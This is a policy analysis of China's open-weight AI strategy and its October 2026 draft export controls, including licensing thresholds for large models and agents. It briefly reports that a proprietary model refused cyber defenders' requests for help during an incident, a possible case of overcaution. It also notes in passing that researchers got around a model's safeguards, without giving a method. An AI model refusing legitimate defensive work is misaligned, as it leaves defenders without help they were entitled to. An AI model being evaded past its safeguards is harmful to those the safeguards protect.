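# Whether China's open-weight AI strategy conflicts with export controls on AI technology

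## China's open models and its promise to share AI

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot publish strong AI models that anyone can download. China's government encourages this and has made sharing AI with developing countries a central part of its diplomacy. But in 2026 it consulted companies about limiting foreign access to their best models, and on 16 October it published a draft that would put 23 AI technologies under export control. This raises the question of whether a state can encourage its companies to share a technology with the world while requiring them to ask permission before exporting it.

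On the evidence so far, China can restrict exports of some AI technologies and still keep its promise to share AI. Its leaders have promised openness in general terms, usually with a condition about security, so a rule that holds back some sensitive technologies does not break those promises. Controls would conflict with the promises if they covered the downloadable files of the most capable models, because those files are the most useful thing that many foreign developers have received from China. The October text is a draft, and much depends on how the final version treats these files.

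### Weights, downloads and API access

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. Anyone with the file of weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes this file, often without the training data or code used to produce it. Chinese officials usually call such models "open source", though that term implies a fuller release in ordinary software. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own servers. Users send requests over the internet through an application programming interface (API) and receive only the answers.

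Publishing a model's weights matters for export control because the developer cannot stop people from using copies they have already downloaded. A developer that sells only API access can refuse customers from a given country or shut off the service at any time.

Many users of open models never download the weights. Running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars in hardware, as Graham Webster, a Stanford scholar of Chinese technology policy, points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). A user in Nairobi, for example, may instead rent API access to a Chinese model from a hosting company outside China. That user depends on the host, but the Chinese developer can't cut off access. A company can also install a model, open or closed, on servers abroad, which is called local deployment.

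### The export catalogue before October 2026

China's main instrument for controlling technology exports is the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology first issued it in 2001 and revised it in 2008, 2020, 2023 and July 2025. A commerce ministry spokesperson explained the system at the last of these revisions, in remarks translated in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* (2025). Exporting a technology means transferring it out of China through trade, investment or economic and technological cooperation. What the exporter must do depends on the technology's place in the catalogue:

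| Status | Rule for the exporter |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | No export |
| Restricted | Export only with a licence |
| Not listed | Free export, but the exporter must register the contract |

Each entry on the list names a technology and its "control points", the particular techniques that the entry covers. In July 2025, the ministries added the preparation of battery cathode materials as a restricted technology with three control points. At the same time, they removed traditional Chinese building techniques, and the spokesperson presented the removal as a way of sharing China's achievements with the world. Officials were already using the list both to share and to withhold technology well before the proposal to add 23 AI technologies to it.

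The ministries have a lot of discretion over which technology exports to prohibit and which to restrict. The catalogue's principles allow controls for national security, the public interest, public morality, health, the environment and treaty obligations (*Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, 2025). The grounds for restricting a technology match the grounds for prohibiting it almost word for word. CSET also interprets the battery additions as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in that field. If that is right, a technology becomes a candidate for control when China does well in it, and Chinese companies have done well in open-weight AI.

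The catalogue is separate from China's dual-use controls, which have two lists of their own. Those controls rest on the Export Control Law of 2020 and cover goods, technologies and services with both civilian and military uses. The catalogue covers only technologies, and its legal basis is the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on technology imports and exports. The government can add a technology to it without showing a military use. The spokesperson said the 2025 revision aimed to protect "national economic security and development interests", which is broad enough to cover technologies that matter mainly for commercial reasons.

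### What Beijing has promised

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China would promote open-source AI and was willing to share its advances (Taipei Times, 2025). On 26 July the conference published the thirteen-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). The plan is addressed to "all parties" rather than to China alone, and it creates no legal duties.

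The plan's fifth point, on open source, favours cross-border open-source communities, "secure, reliable open-source platforms" and the open sharing of technical documentation, including API documentation. It also calls for a compliance system for open source and for safety guidelines that open-source communities would have to implement. It ends with a call to "enable the open flow of non-sensitive technology resources". The plan does not define "non-sensitive" or mention model weights, so a ministry could later class a model as sensitive without contradicting the plan's wording.

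Two other points concern the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The fourth promises to help these countries in "truly accessing and utilizing AI". The twelfth covers capacity-building, which means helping countries develop and use AI for themselves. Its examples are infrastructure, joint laboratories, mutual recognition of safety assessments, training, industry matchmaking and datasets, but not models. The tenth point, on security, supports risk assessment, tiered management of AI systems, emergency response, and ways of tracing AI services to prevent misuse. Tracing is much harder for a model file that strangers have copied and modified than for a service that runs on the developer's servers.

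A year later Xi Jinping spoke at the conference himself, on 17 July. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers the speech Xi's most in-depth discussion of AI to date. In the official English version, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), Xi offered four "observations". In the first, he urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". In the second, he asked them to make AI "secure and controllable" and to keep it "always under human control". In the same passage he opposed "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI", which Sheehan takes as a dig at the United States. Near the end of the speech, he called for constantly refining measures "to forestall loss of control".

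Xi's concrete offers were 5,000 places in training and seminar programmes for developing countries over five years, AI application centres with six regional groupings, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese weather-warning system. He did not pledge any models or weights. On the same day, the state planning agency and other departments issued an action plan for international cooperation that includes open-source development among its eight areas of work, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

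Webster thinks some listeners misread the line on open source when they concluded that China was strengthening its commitment to open-weight releases. The wording dates from a 2017 national AI plan, written before large language models existed, and then referred to open-source development and technology sharing in general. Xi's pairing of openness with control also follows his old formula that development and security depend on each other, and China's regulation on generative AI requires "equal emphasis" on the two. Webster thinks the government knows these aims can conflict, insists on pursuing both, and has not yet decided how to balance them.

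Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, reached a similar view by comparing the text with earlier ones. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 had a very similar single line on encouraging open source, so Sheehan treats the new one as a restatement of the status quo. He had expected something stronger if the leadership were fully set on this course, since open models are China's biggest selling point abroad. He also noticed the proverb with which Xi began his conclusion, about the wise man who adapts to changes. To Sheehan it suggests that the speech describes the current plan and that the plan may change. (He warns that he could be over-reading it.)

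It is less clear what Xi means by control. According to Sheehan, "controllable" in the 2010s referred loosely to the state's control over its own AI technology, and the fear of humans losing control of AI entered official texts in the early 2020s. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies makes the same point in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the speech. She adds that it is unclear whether the talk of AI export controls comes from worry about unsafe models or about know-how leaking abroad. Export controls directly address the leaking of know-how, which happens through any transfer to a foreigner, but an unsafe model is dangerous within China too and calls first for testing before release.

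Kristy Loke, who researches China's AI governance, is more confident that openness will last. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, she describes it as a long-term orientation that grew out of years of American technology restrictions and culminated in the speech. She thinks China wants to keep sharing know-how, infrastructure and resources, and that whether it does so through open weights is "almost beside the point". She expects risk tiers and testing for open models and sees little incentive for a blanket ban. Sheehan and Webster would probably accept much of that forecast. But Loke's broad sense of openness also makes the promise easy to keep. A government could run training courses in thirty countries, license every strong model and still call itself open, without helping developers who want the model weights.

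### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's promise to share AI now has an institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed the agreement founding it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) gives its aims as international cooperation on AI and global AI governance. No major Western democracy is among the founders, which include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries by the count in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

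More countries have joined since. Representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Viet Nam came to sign the agreement on 31 July, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, and Beijing Daily published the text in *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson put the number of founding members at 38 and said that China had been the first to ratify, Cao and Sun (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. He also spoke of getting the organisation running as work still to do.

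Outsiders mostly see WAICO as a rival to American efforts. PBS reports that George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, said it can be viewed as China's answer to Pax Silica, the US-led initiative on AI supply chains. In DigiChina's collection, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls it a way to draw developing countries onto Chinese technology. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the conference, thinks rivalry is a real motive but that the work (training, computing power, data) closely matches what the United Nations wants to fund. Sheehan suspects China will follow through less on its promises than it did on the Belt and Road Initiative, its overseas infrastructure programme, because government revenue has dried up. He thinks the 5,000 places could turn out to be a very modest programme.

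If the training stays modest and WAICO is still setting up, open weights do more to fulfill China's promise to share AI than the official lists of projects suggest. They cost the Chinese state little and are already available.

The October draft did not change the diplomatic language. On 26 October, ten days after the draft was published, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson described a new progress report on China's capacity-building plan. *外交部：欢迎更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Li and Xie, 2026) quotes him as saying that access to technology is the starting point and independent development the goal. The report favours open source and a joint effort to supply "models, data, talent" and other inputs, whereas the twelfth point of the 2025 plan does not explicitly include models among the things to be supplied.

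### Why companies publish weights, and what the state gains

The companies have their own reasons to release open models. DeepSeek's release of a strong reasoning model in January 2025 brought it worldwide attention, and Webster argues that other start-ups concluded that an open release helps a young company find investors and staff. American export controls also limit the supply of advanced chips, and a company with few chips has trouble serving many users while it trains its next model. If it publishes the weights, others can run the model on their own hardware.

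Companies can still earn money from models whose weights they publish. Moonshot has sought a share of the revenue of outside firms that host its models, and Alibaba has followed. Alibaba kept the most powerful version of its Qwen 3.6 series behind an API, but soon resumed publishing weights for its top models with Qwen 3.8. Webster thinks the closed release was most likely a commercial decision, since Alibaba runs a huge cloud business and can serve customers itself. Heads of Chinese AI labs told Graylin much the same in July. They reported no government pressure to close their models, although the press was already writing about talks on restricting foreign access. Schaefer expects companies to be more tempted to close their models as training gets more expensive. Companies could therefore stop publishing weights even if no official forbids it, so a fall in open releases would not by itself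 prove that export controls had caused it.

Open models benefit the Chinese state partly through reputation. DeepSeek showed that China was not as far behind as many had thought, and people who build on Chinese models may think better of China or buy Chinese cloud services. Cheap open models also put pressure on American companies' prices while Washington is restricting China's access to chips. Schaefer goes further and sees a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to make the world dependent on Chinese technology while America lacks cheap, open alternatives. Loke stresses that accessible models spread AI through China's own economy faster.

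Nobody can measure foreign use exactly, because developers can't see copies running on other people's private servers. Webster describes Alibaba's Qwen models as widely adopted and part of workflows around the world. Commercial evidence also suggests wide foreign use. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese labs earn little at home from text models and general assistants, that foreign demand for running models now drives their growth, and that a rising share of their revenue comes from abroad. Their collection also describes a case from July 2026 in which defenders at Hugging Face, the American platform for sharing models, responded to a cyber incident involving OpenAI. They turned to the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 because a proprietary American model had refused their requests for help.

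### Three ways the policies could conflict

The first possible conflict is legal. Xi encourages companies to publish the weights of strong models, but the catalogue could make it an offence to do so without a licence. The catalogue would take precedence because speeches and action plans are not legally binding. There might be no formal contradiction, since the 2025 plan promised an open flow only of "non-sensitive" resources and listing a technology in effect classifies it as sensitive. A company would still have to know whether the catalogue covered its model before releasing it. The old rules are hard to apply to open releases, because they define exports in terms of trade, investment and cooperation and require a contract to be registered, while a public download may have no buyer and no contract.

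Controls may also fail in practice because weights can be copied. Licensing gives the ministry power over a technology only while the exporter still holds it. Once a company publishes a model's weights, copies sit on servers in many countries, and Chinese officials cannot recall them. The sharing policy therefore undermines the controls even if the law is clear, because officials can hold back a model only before its release.

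The third conflict is over trust, which Beijing could start to lose before the ministry refuses any licences. A hospital or start-up that builds on a Chinese open model can keep its copy, but it also relies on getting the next version, with its corrections and improvements. If Beijing can withhold that version, the user depends on a supplier that can cut it off, which is what China's diplomats criticise about the United States. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai warn that export controls can narrow the choices of smaller countries, and that AI cooperation should not create new technological dependence. Their warning is about great-power rivalry in general, but it applies to Chinese controls as well as American ones. How much trust Beijing would lose depends on the alternatives. While cheap, open American models remain scarce, a government in the Global South may keep using Qwen despite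 the risk.

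## The 2026 talks on limiting foreign access to Chinese models

The possibility that Beijing would withhold future models became public on 7 July 2026, ten days before Xi's speech in Shanghai. Reuters reported that officials had been meeting technology companies for about a month to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, a story the Straits Times (2026) ran as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*. On 21 July the Financial Times published a second account, which TechRepublic (2026) summarised in *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

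Reuters relied on unnamed people who were not authorized to speak to the press, and TechRepublic's summary names no source inside the talks either. The commerce ministry, the state planning agency and the three companies Reuters identified did not answer its questions.

### Who met and what they discussed

The commerce ministry led the meetings, and officials from the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, attended. The companies included Alibaba; ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes the Doubao models; and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), the start-up that makes the GLM models. All three have both closed and open models. Neither Reuters nor TechRepublic lists DeepSeek or Moonshot among the participants.

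| Proposal under discussion | Reported by |
|---|---|
| Limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones | Reuters, from three people |
| Limits on both closed and open models | Reuters, from two of them |
| Making leaks or theft of AI technology a national security offence | Reuters, from one person |
| Limits on who may fund Chinese AI start-ups | Reuters, from the same person |
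| No foreign downloads of the most advanced models' weights | Financial Times |
| Limits on sending training data abroad | Financial Times |
| Barring foreign firms such as Qualcomm and TSMC from making advanced chips to Chinese companies' designs | Financial Times |
| Closer review of foreign takeovers in strategic fields such as AI agents | Financial Times |

Reuters wrote about restricting "access", which could include API access. In the Financial Times version, foreigners could no longer download the weights of the best models but could still use those models online. Foreign developers would lose the ability to run and modify the models themselves, while Chinese companies would keep their foreign customers. The October draft made much the same distinction. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), a social media account affiliated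 with the state broadcaster said the controls would not cover API access, websites or apps. That makes the Financial Times version more credible on this point.

In July, officials were still discussing the scope of the limits, which might apply only to future models, according to two of Reuters' sources. Reuters could not establish whether or when the limits would take effect. The Financial Times reported that the ministry was still collecting companies' views and that the measures could go into the next revision of the export catalogue.

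Officials kept praising openness in public while the talks continued. On 9 July, two days after the Reuters story, the Foreign Ministry said that China uses open-source models to lower costs for developing countries (People's Daily's *China will use AI conference to push inclusive, beneficial AI* (2026)). A week later, its spokesperson Lin Jian said China strongly opposed technological blockades in AI (Sputnik's *China Opposes Technical Blockade in AI* (2026)). On 27 July, the commerce ministry itself responded to American threats of sanctions by saying that Chinese AI companies balanced self-reliance with open cooperation (Global Times' *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026)). Lin's statement would be the hardest to maintain if China limited access, since a country that couldn't download the best Chinese models might well call that a blockade.

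### Where the three-level scheme came from

Many accounts of the talks describe a scheme that would sort open models by sensitivity. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, while more advanced technology would go through a security review. Developers could not publish the most sensitive frontier models, or could offer them only within China.

The scheme comes from a roundtable of Chinese legal experts held in May 2026, before the reported meetings. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of the discussion. Reuters could not learn how the ministry's restrictions might work, and cited the roundtable as a possible hint.

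Some later accounts lost that distinction. Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, wrote in *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) that the proposed controls included simple licensing for weaker models and closer monitoring for stronger ones. In context, he seems to mean the ministry's proposals. He also credited Reuters with reporting that the ministry wanted harsher penalties for distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). Reuters had mentioned only leaks and theft, citing a single source. The newsletter Gradient Flow, in *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, was more careful and called the scheme an "unofficial proposal". The scheme appeared in a court journal, which suggests that official legal circles considered the idea respectable, but there is no evidence that the commerce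 ministry had adopted it.

The idea was still under discussion in November, when Liu Dayiheng, who leads work on Alibaba's Qwen language models, criticised it at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. The version he discussed would allow free access to weak models, conditional access to middling ones and restricted access to strong ones. Jia Jiye (2026) reported his objection in *在乌镇，对话开源AI的未来*, for China Youth Daily. Liu thinks developers may be underestimating what today's models can do, because better post-training (further training of a finished model) could unlock abilities in them years from now. In that case, a regulator who had classed a model as weak would have been wrong. He would rather look outside the model, to laws and industry norms.

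Liu is probably right that any sorting will contain mistakes. But if a model may turn out stronger than it looks and, as he also said, nobody can recall it, there is reason for more caution before release. A regulator could use his argument to lower the threshold for review.

### The case for limits

Part of the case concerns cyberattacks. In 2026 Anthropic developed Mythos, a model for cybersecurity professionals that can quickly find weaknesses in software. Two of Reuters' sources said the Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use it against China. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, has said publicly that China needs its own Mythos.

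Neither worry alone is a reason to keep Chinese models from foreigners, since doing so would not protect Chinese servers from Mythos. The argument also requires that Chinese models are becoming dangerous themselves. The risk consultancy RANE describes Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as almost as proficient as Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. An attacker who has the weights of such a model can try to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot cut off access by closing an account. This is a serious reason to restrict the strongest models, but not the many smaller ones.

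It is less certain that this reasoning influenced the officials. Burnham thinks they were worried about the cyber capabilities of China's own AI sector, but Reuters' sources described fear of an American model. Contacts close to the regulators told Graylin in July that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information, and he found little attention to catastrophic misuse (Graylin and colleagues).

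The American example may have mattered more. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its model for the general public, Fable 5, days after their release. RANE links the order to a report by Amazon that researchers had got around Mythos 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls about three weeks later, though Anthropic still offered Mythos only to selected American organisations. The department had asserted that giving someone access to a model counts as an export, a position that lawyers at Mayer Brown (2026) call novel.

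The consultancy Trivium China interprets the talks this way. Its note *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) points out that the US government works with AI companies to control who gets tools like Mythos, and concludes that "Beijing wants a similar function." This interpretation fits the Reuters report better than the Financial Times one. Washington cut off an online service whose weights Anthropic had never published, whereas the Chinese proposal of late July would have kept the online service and stopped the downloads. A government worried mainly about foreign hackers might want to restrict both, although a company can monitor how customers use its service. Stopping only the downloads makes more sense if the aim is to keep technology under Chinese control.

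Beijing was already pursuing that aim before the American order. In April the planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China. In early June the authorities tightened their rules on overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology and data. They also investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control law, according to Reuters' sources. A Hoover Institution (2026) press list describes the subject of the Financial Times story, by Zijing Wu and Ryan McMorrow, as ways to stop the West acquiring China's "advanced technologies and star start-ups".

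The Manus case is a good argument for reviewing takeovers and foreign funding, but a poor one for restricting open weights. A foreign buyer of a start-up gets its staff, customers and secret methods, none of which come with a model file. A company that publishes its weights has also chosen to let rivals have them. If officials were mainly concerned about Manus, they could have dealt with the problem without restricting open releases.

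### The objections

Companies told the regulators that tighter controls could slow innovation and make it harder for them to compete abroad, because fewer foreigners would adopt their technology. This comes from TechRepublic's account of Financial Times reporting, which does not specify which company said what. The companies have an interest in avoiding tighter controls, but their concern is plausible because their growth now depends heavily on foreign customers.

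The force of the warning about competition depends on where the ministry sets the threshold. Requiring companies to file a notice for small models would do little commercial harm. The damage would come from holding back their future flagship models, which the talks were about, because flagship releases win attention and persuade developers to choose one family of models over another. Gradient Flow was already advising businesses that build on Chinese models to keep a backup provider and to stop assuming that every future Chinese release would have downloadable weights. A threshold high enough to catch only models with exceptional hacking ability would do much less harm, at least until ordinary flagships reached it too.

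On innovation, Liu said at Wuzhen that open models let scholars who lack computing power take part in AI research, and let people serve small languages and specialised trades that the big companies ignore. Few of those people can afford to run the largest models, so most of what Liu describes could continue under a rule that restricted only those models, provided companies could still publish small models derived from them. Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, made an argument that does apply to the largest models. He said a company that closes its technology to hold off competitors may stay ahead for a while, but it delays the benefits for society as a whole.

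Commentators also saw a commercial opportunity that Beijing could waste. The American order of 12 June had shown customers that they could lose access to a leading US model overnight. Ashutosh Sureka, relaying a Financial Times article from that month, presented this as a warning to companies choosing an AI supplier. Burnham believes such "whiplash" has driven more American firms to Chinese models. Chinese models were already popular before the order, and their price had also helped. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost roughly a sixtieth of what Anthropic charged, by Sureka's account. If Beijing started withholding models at short notice, Chinese models would no longer have an advantage in reliability, only in price.

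Continued API access would preserve part of this market, but not the customers who refuse to send their data to a Chinese company's servers. Microsoft was reportedly considering a version of DeepSeek hosted in the United States, which would require the weights. Feng Wen, chief architect at the Chinese developer MiniMax, said at Wuzhen that open models had become a very good base for companies that want to run AI privately. A ban on downloads would hurt these customers most, but only if they need the strongest models.

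Other Chinese commentators dispute that openness is the source of the danger. Fu Hongyu, Jia Kai and Peng Jingzhi (2026), in *人工智能开源的价值、风险与生态治理研究*, argued in February that open-source AI creates no "incremental risk" and that regulators should not treat it as a separate target. If they are right, the objection covers every open model, including the strongest. Liu supports open release but accepts that open models have safety problems that closed ones lack. His better reply to the cyber argument is that defenders can use open models too, as Hugging Face did in July. That counts against restricting even a model with strong hacking skills, but only if defenders gain more from the release than attackers do, and he offered no evidence on which side gains more.

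### What the lab leaders said

Lab heads told Graylin at the Shanghai conference in mid-July, after the Reuters story, that they felt no government pressure to close their models. DeepSeek, which he reports is now partly state-owned, intended to keep publishing its models. He suggests that the labs may not yet have known about the plans, officials may have disagreed among themselves, or the restriction under discussion may have been narrower than a general move to closed models.

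Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai probably knew about the talks, since Reuters reported that they attended, but labs that did not attend may not have known. Internal disagreement is possible, but neither news report gives evidence of it. A narrow restriction is the best explanation, because both reports concern only the most advanced models and Reuters' sources said the limits might apply only to future ones. A lab head could have attended such a consultation and still said truthfully that nobody had asked him to close anything. He might also have been reluctant to complain about the government to a visitor from an American think tank.

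## The October 2026 draft and how it treats open models

The draft released on 16 October restricts open models less than the ban on foreign downloads that the Financial Times reported in July. Online use would remain unrestricted and companies could still publish weights, but they would need a licence to publish those of their strongest models. The commerce ministry promises to issue these licences almost immediately.

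The commerce and science ministries set out the proposal in Announcement No. 48 (2026) and took comments until 15 November. A commerce ministry spokesperson explained it in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a set of answers that CCTV News carried the same day. A week later Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, reported in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) that officials had begun preparing the draft in the first half of the year. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, two lawyers who took part in the discussions, told Yuyuan Tantian that some of the AI entries had changed since a first version a few months earlier, and that the draft reflected many of the companies' concerns. Companies may therefore have persuaded the ministry not to ban downloads, though the lawyers did not describe the earlier version.

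### What the ministries want to list

The ministries propose adding 40 technologies to the export catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. They would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 and restrict the export of the other 26. The AI group covers large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

The announcement leaves the thresholds to an annex. Yuyuan Tantian and Rong Zhihui, who wrote *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026) for the magazine South Reviews, give the same three numerical tests for large models, and Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) gives the wording of two of the prohibited entries. These are the entries that matter most for models:

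| Technology | Proposed status | What brings it under the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Large models that provide a service after training on China's "core data" | Prohibited | The data, whatever the model's size |
| Large models that provide a service after training on "important data" | Restricted | The data, whatever the model's size |
| Core technology of large models | Restricted | Any one of: 10²⁶ floating-point operations of computation; 2 trillion parameters; capability in the world's top ten |
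| High-performance agents | Restricted | Thresholds for planning, teamwork or use of tools |
| The same agents, built specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited | The thresholds plus the sensitive use |
| AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Prohibited | The ministry's answers give only the name |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Restricted | The ministry's answers give only the name |

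Chinese data security law classifies some sensitive data as "important data" and the more sensitive data as "core data". Floating-point operations are single arithmetic steps, and parameters are a model's individual weights.

The top-ten test is the oddest of the three because neither account says whose ranking counts or on what date. A model's rank depends on which tests the ranker chose and what rivals released that month, so a company could find out only after training a model that it is restricted. The test also covers models that the size limit would miss. DeepSeek V4 Pro is under the limit, with 1.6 trillion parameters by Rong's count, but ranks in the top ten. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion. The spokesperson called the scope "precise and limited". That is fair for AI as a whole, since thousands of smaller models fall outside it,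 but the scope is hardly limited for flagship models.

Agents are systems that use a model to carry out a task in many steps, and Rong reports three alternative tests for them:

- The agent can break a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, with 80% accuracy in dividing up the work and 90% success on the steps.
- At least 60 agents can work at once, taking no more than twice as long as a single agent and reaching 85% consistency.
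- The agent can choose among at least 200 outside tools with 90% accuracy, and succeeds 90% of the time when it combines three or more.

Another test covers systems that make fast decisions in changing conditions. To meet it, a system must, among other things, react within 200 milliseconds and outplay 90% of humans on standard games. Rong expects the test to cover the engines behind Chinese programs that play *StarCraft II*, but not commercial games.

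All these percentages depend on which tasks the tester picks, and Rong mentions no standard set. The line between a model and an agent is also somewhat unclear. Developers now train models to plan and use tools by themselves, so a model well under 2 trillion parameters might meet one of the agent tests on its own.

### One model, several routes abroad

Suppose a company in Hangzhou finishes a flagship model with 2.5 trillion parameters. The company did not train the model on core or important data or build it for hacking. The model would still be a restricted technology because of its size, whatever its rank.

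The company first offers the model through an API, a website and an app, all running on servers in China. It doesn't need a licence for this. The spokesperson's test is whether restricted technology leaves China, and in this case only the model's answers do. Software that foreign customers rent online is treated the same way.

Next the company makes a small version that runs on a phone. The spokesperson said the controls also do not cover "lightweight" deployment on users' own devices, although in this case a file of weights does leave the country. Presumably a small version reveals little of what makes the flagship valuable. The spokesperson did not say how large a version can be and still count as lightweight.

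The company then puts the full model on its own cloud servers in Frankfurt to give its European customers faster service. This is local deployment, which counts as an export. But the company still controls the machines, and the ministry regards the risk as "relatively controllable", so an automatic licence may be available.

If a bank in Jakarta asks to run the model on its own servers to keep customer data in the building, the company needs an ordinary licence, which the ministry can refuse. The company could argue that the risk is controllable here too, since the spokesperson gave a company's own cloud only as an example, but the spokesperson gave no assurance that this argument would work.

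Finally the company publishes the weights. The ministry would treat this as an export of AI technology and give it an automatic licence, under which companies could "basically" export as soon as they file. After that the model should fall under another provision, which exempts technology that has already entered the public domain through open source or academic papers. According to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), models that companies have already opened are outside the controls, and future open releases can use the automatic licence.

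The bank in Jakarta can now download the model like anyone else. Under the draft, a private copy for one bank would therefore face a stricter check than a public copy for the whole world. This makes more sense if the ministry is mainly worried about private deals, and Yuyuan Tantian describes sensitive technology leaving China disguised as commercial cooperation. It makes little sense if the main worry is foreigners holding strong Chinese models. The draft also rewards openness, perhaps on purpose. Rong points out that Moonshot and Alibaba can use the public-domain provision for the open versions of their models, while Baidu can't use it for ERNIE 5.0, which is closed.

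Even after publishing the weights, the company would need a licence to tell the bank how it trained the model, because it would be transferring methods it had never made public. Neither the announcement nor the ministry's answers mention weights. They refer to technology and to open source, a term that Chinese officials use loosely. The ministry very probably means to include open-weight releases, since that is how Chinese companies publish their models, but the final catalogue could easily make this explicit.

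### Whether an automatic licence could cover a prohibited technology

The spokesperson offered automatic licences for open-sourcing "AI technologies", without limiting the offer to restricted ones. Read literally, the offer would let a company publish even a prohibited technology. But the catalogue bans the export of prohibited technologies, and Liu Hongmei told Yuyuan Tantian that the same rule would apply to the new entries.

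The biomedical part of the answers supports her. The ministry would prohibit the export of certain gene-therapy platforms, but it wants Chinese companies to keep licensing them to foreigners, so it excludes that licensing from the controls. For a restricted technology in the same field, it offers an automatic licence. The spokesperson seems to have used automatic licences for restricted technologies and full exclusions for prohibited ones. (The announcement is less precise and mentions automatic licences for the whole field.) If the same logic holds in AI, a company could not publish a model trained on core data, because the ministry has proposed no exclusion for new releases of that kind.

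By contrast, the ministries did not limit the public-domain provision to restricted technology. A malicious-code generator already on the open internet would seem to be outside the controls, even though exporting a new one would be illegal.

It is also unclear whether companies may offer online access to prohibited models. The spokesperson exempted API and app access only for "restricted" models. The general test is whether technology leaves China, so serving a prohibited model from a Chinese data centre should also be allowed, but a cautious company would ask first.

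### General models that are good at hacking

In July the best argument for limits was that a model able to find software flaws could help attackers. The draft has two entries on the subject, one restricted and one prohibited. The spokesperson justified the prohibited entry by saying that "non-state actors" could use such technology against critical infrastructure, defence or government systems. It's unclear whether either entry would cover a general model that is also good at finding software flaws.

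If a model's ability alone is enough to bring it under the controls, a flagship model that is good at finding vulnerabilities would be restricted. This would have little effect on its developer, since an open release would still get an automatic licence. But a model that understands software well enough to find its flaws can usually also write code to exploit them. If that put it under the prohibited entry, the developer could not publish it at all, and the ministry would have banned many of the models whose release it says it wants to encourage.

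The entries more likely cover dedicated tools and methods, such as a system that keeps rewriting a virus so that security software doesn't recognise it. Their names refer to technologies for particular tasks, and the spokesperson said that products made with listed technologies are not controlled. Still, the ministries limited the prohibited agents to those built "specially or mainly" for sensitive uses, and the names of the two hacking entries have no such limit. An official who wanted to stop one release might find the broad reading useful.

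The narrow reading also has an awkward result, because a general model almost as capable as Mythos would get the same automatic licence as a large model that was useless for hacking. The tests for large models measure size, computation and rank, not danger. On this reading, the draft does very little about the cyber risk from open weights.

### The registration already in force

One part of the announcement, an interim registration requirement, took effect immediately. Since 16 October, anyone exporting a technology named in the annex has had to register it with the commerce ministry first, and this requirement lasts until the revised catalogue applies. It also covers exports already under way on that day. It applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under a foreign owner's control, and the ministry can add other cases by notice.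 Exporters must determine for themselves whether the annex covers their technology.

Registration is weaker than licensing because the announcement requires no approval. It also does not distinguish between technologies the ministries want to restrict and those they want to prohibit. For now, exporters apparently only have to register even the technologies the ministries want to prohibit, unless another law forbids the export.

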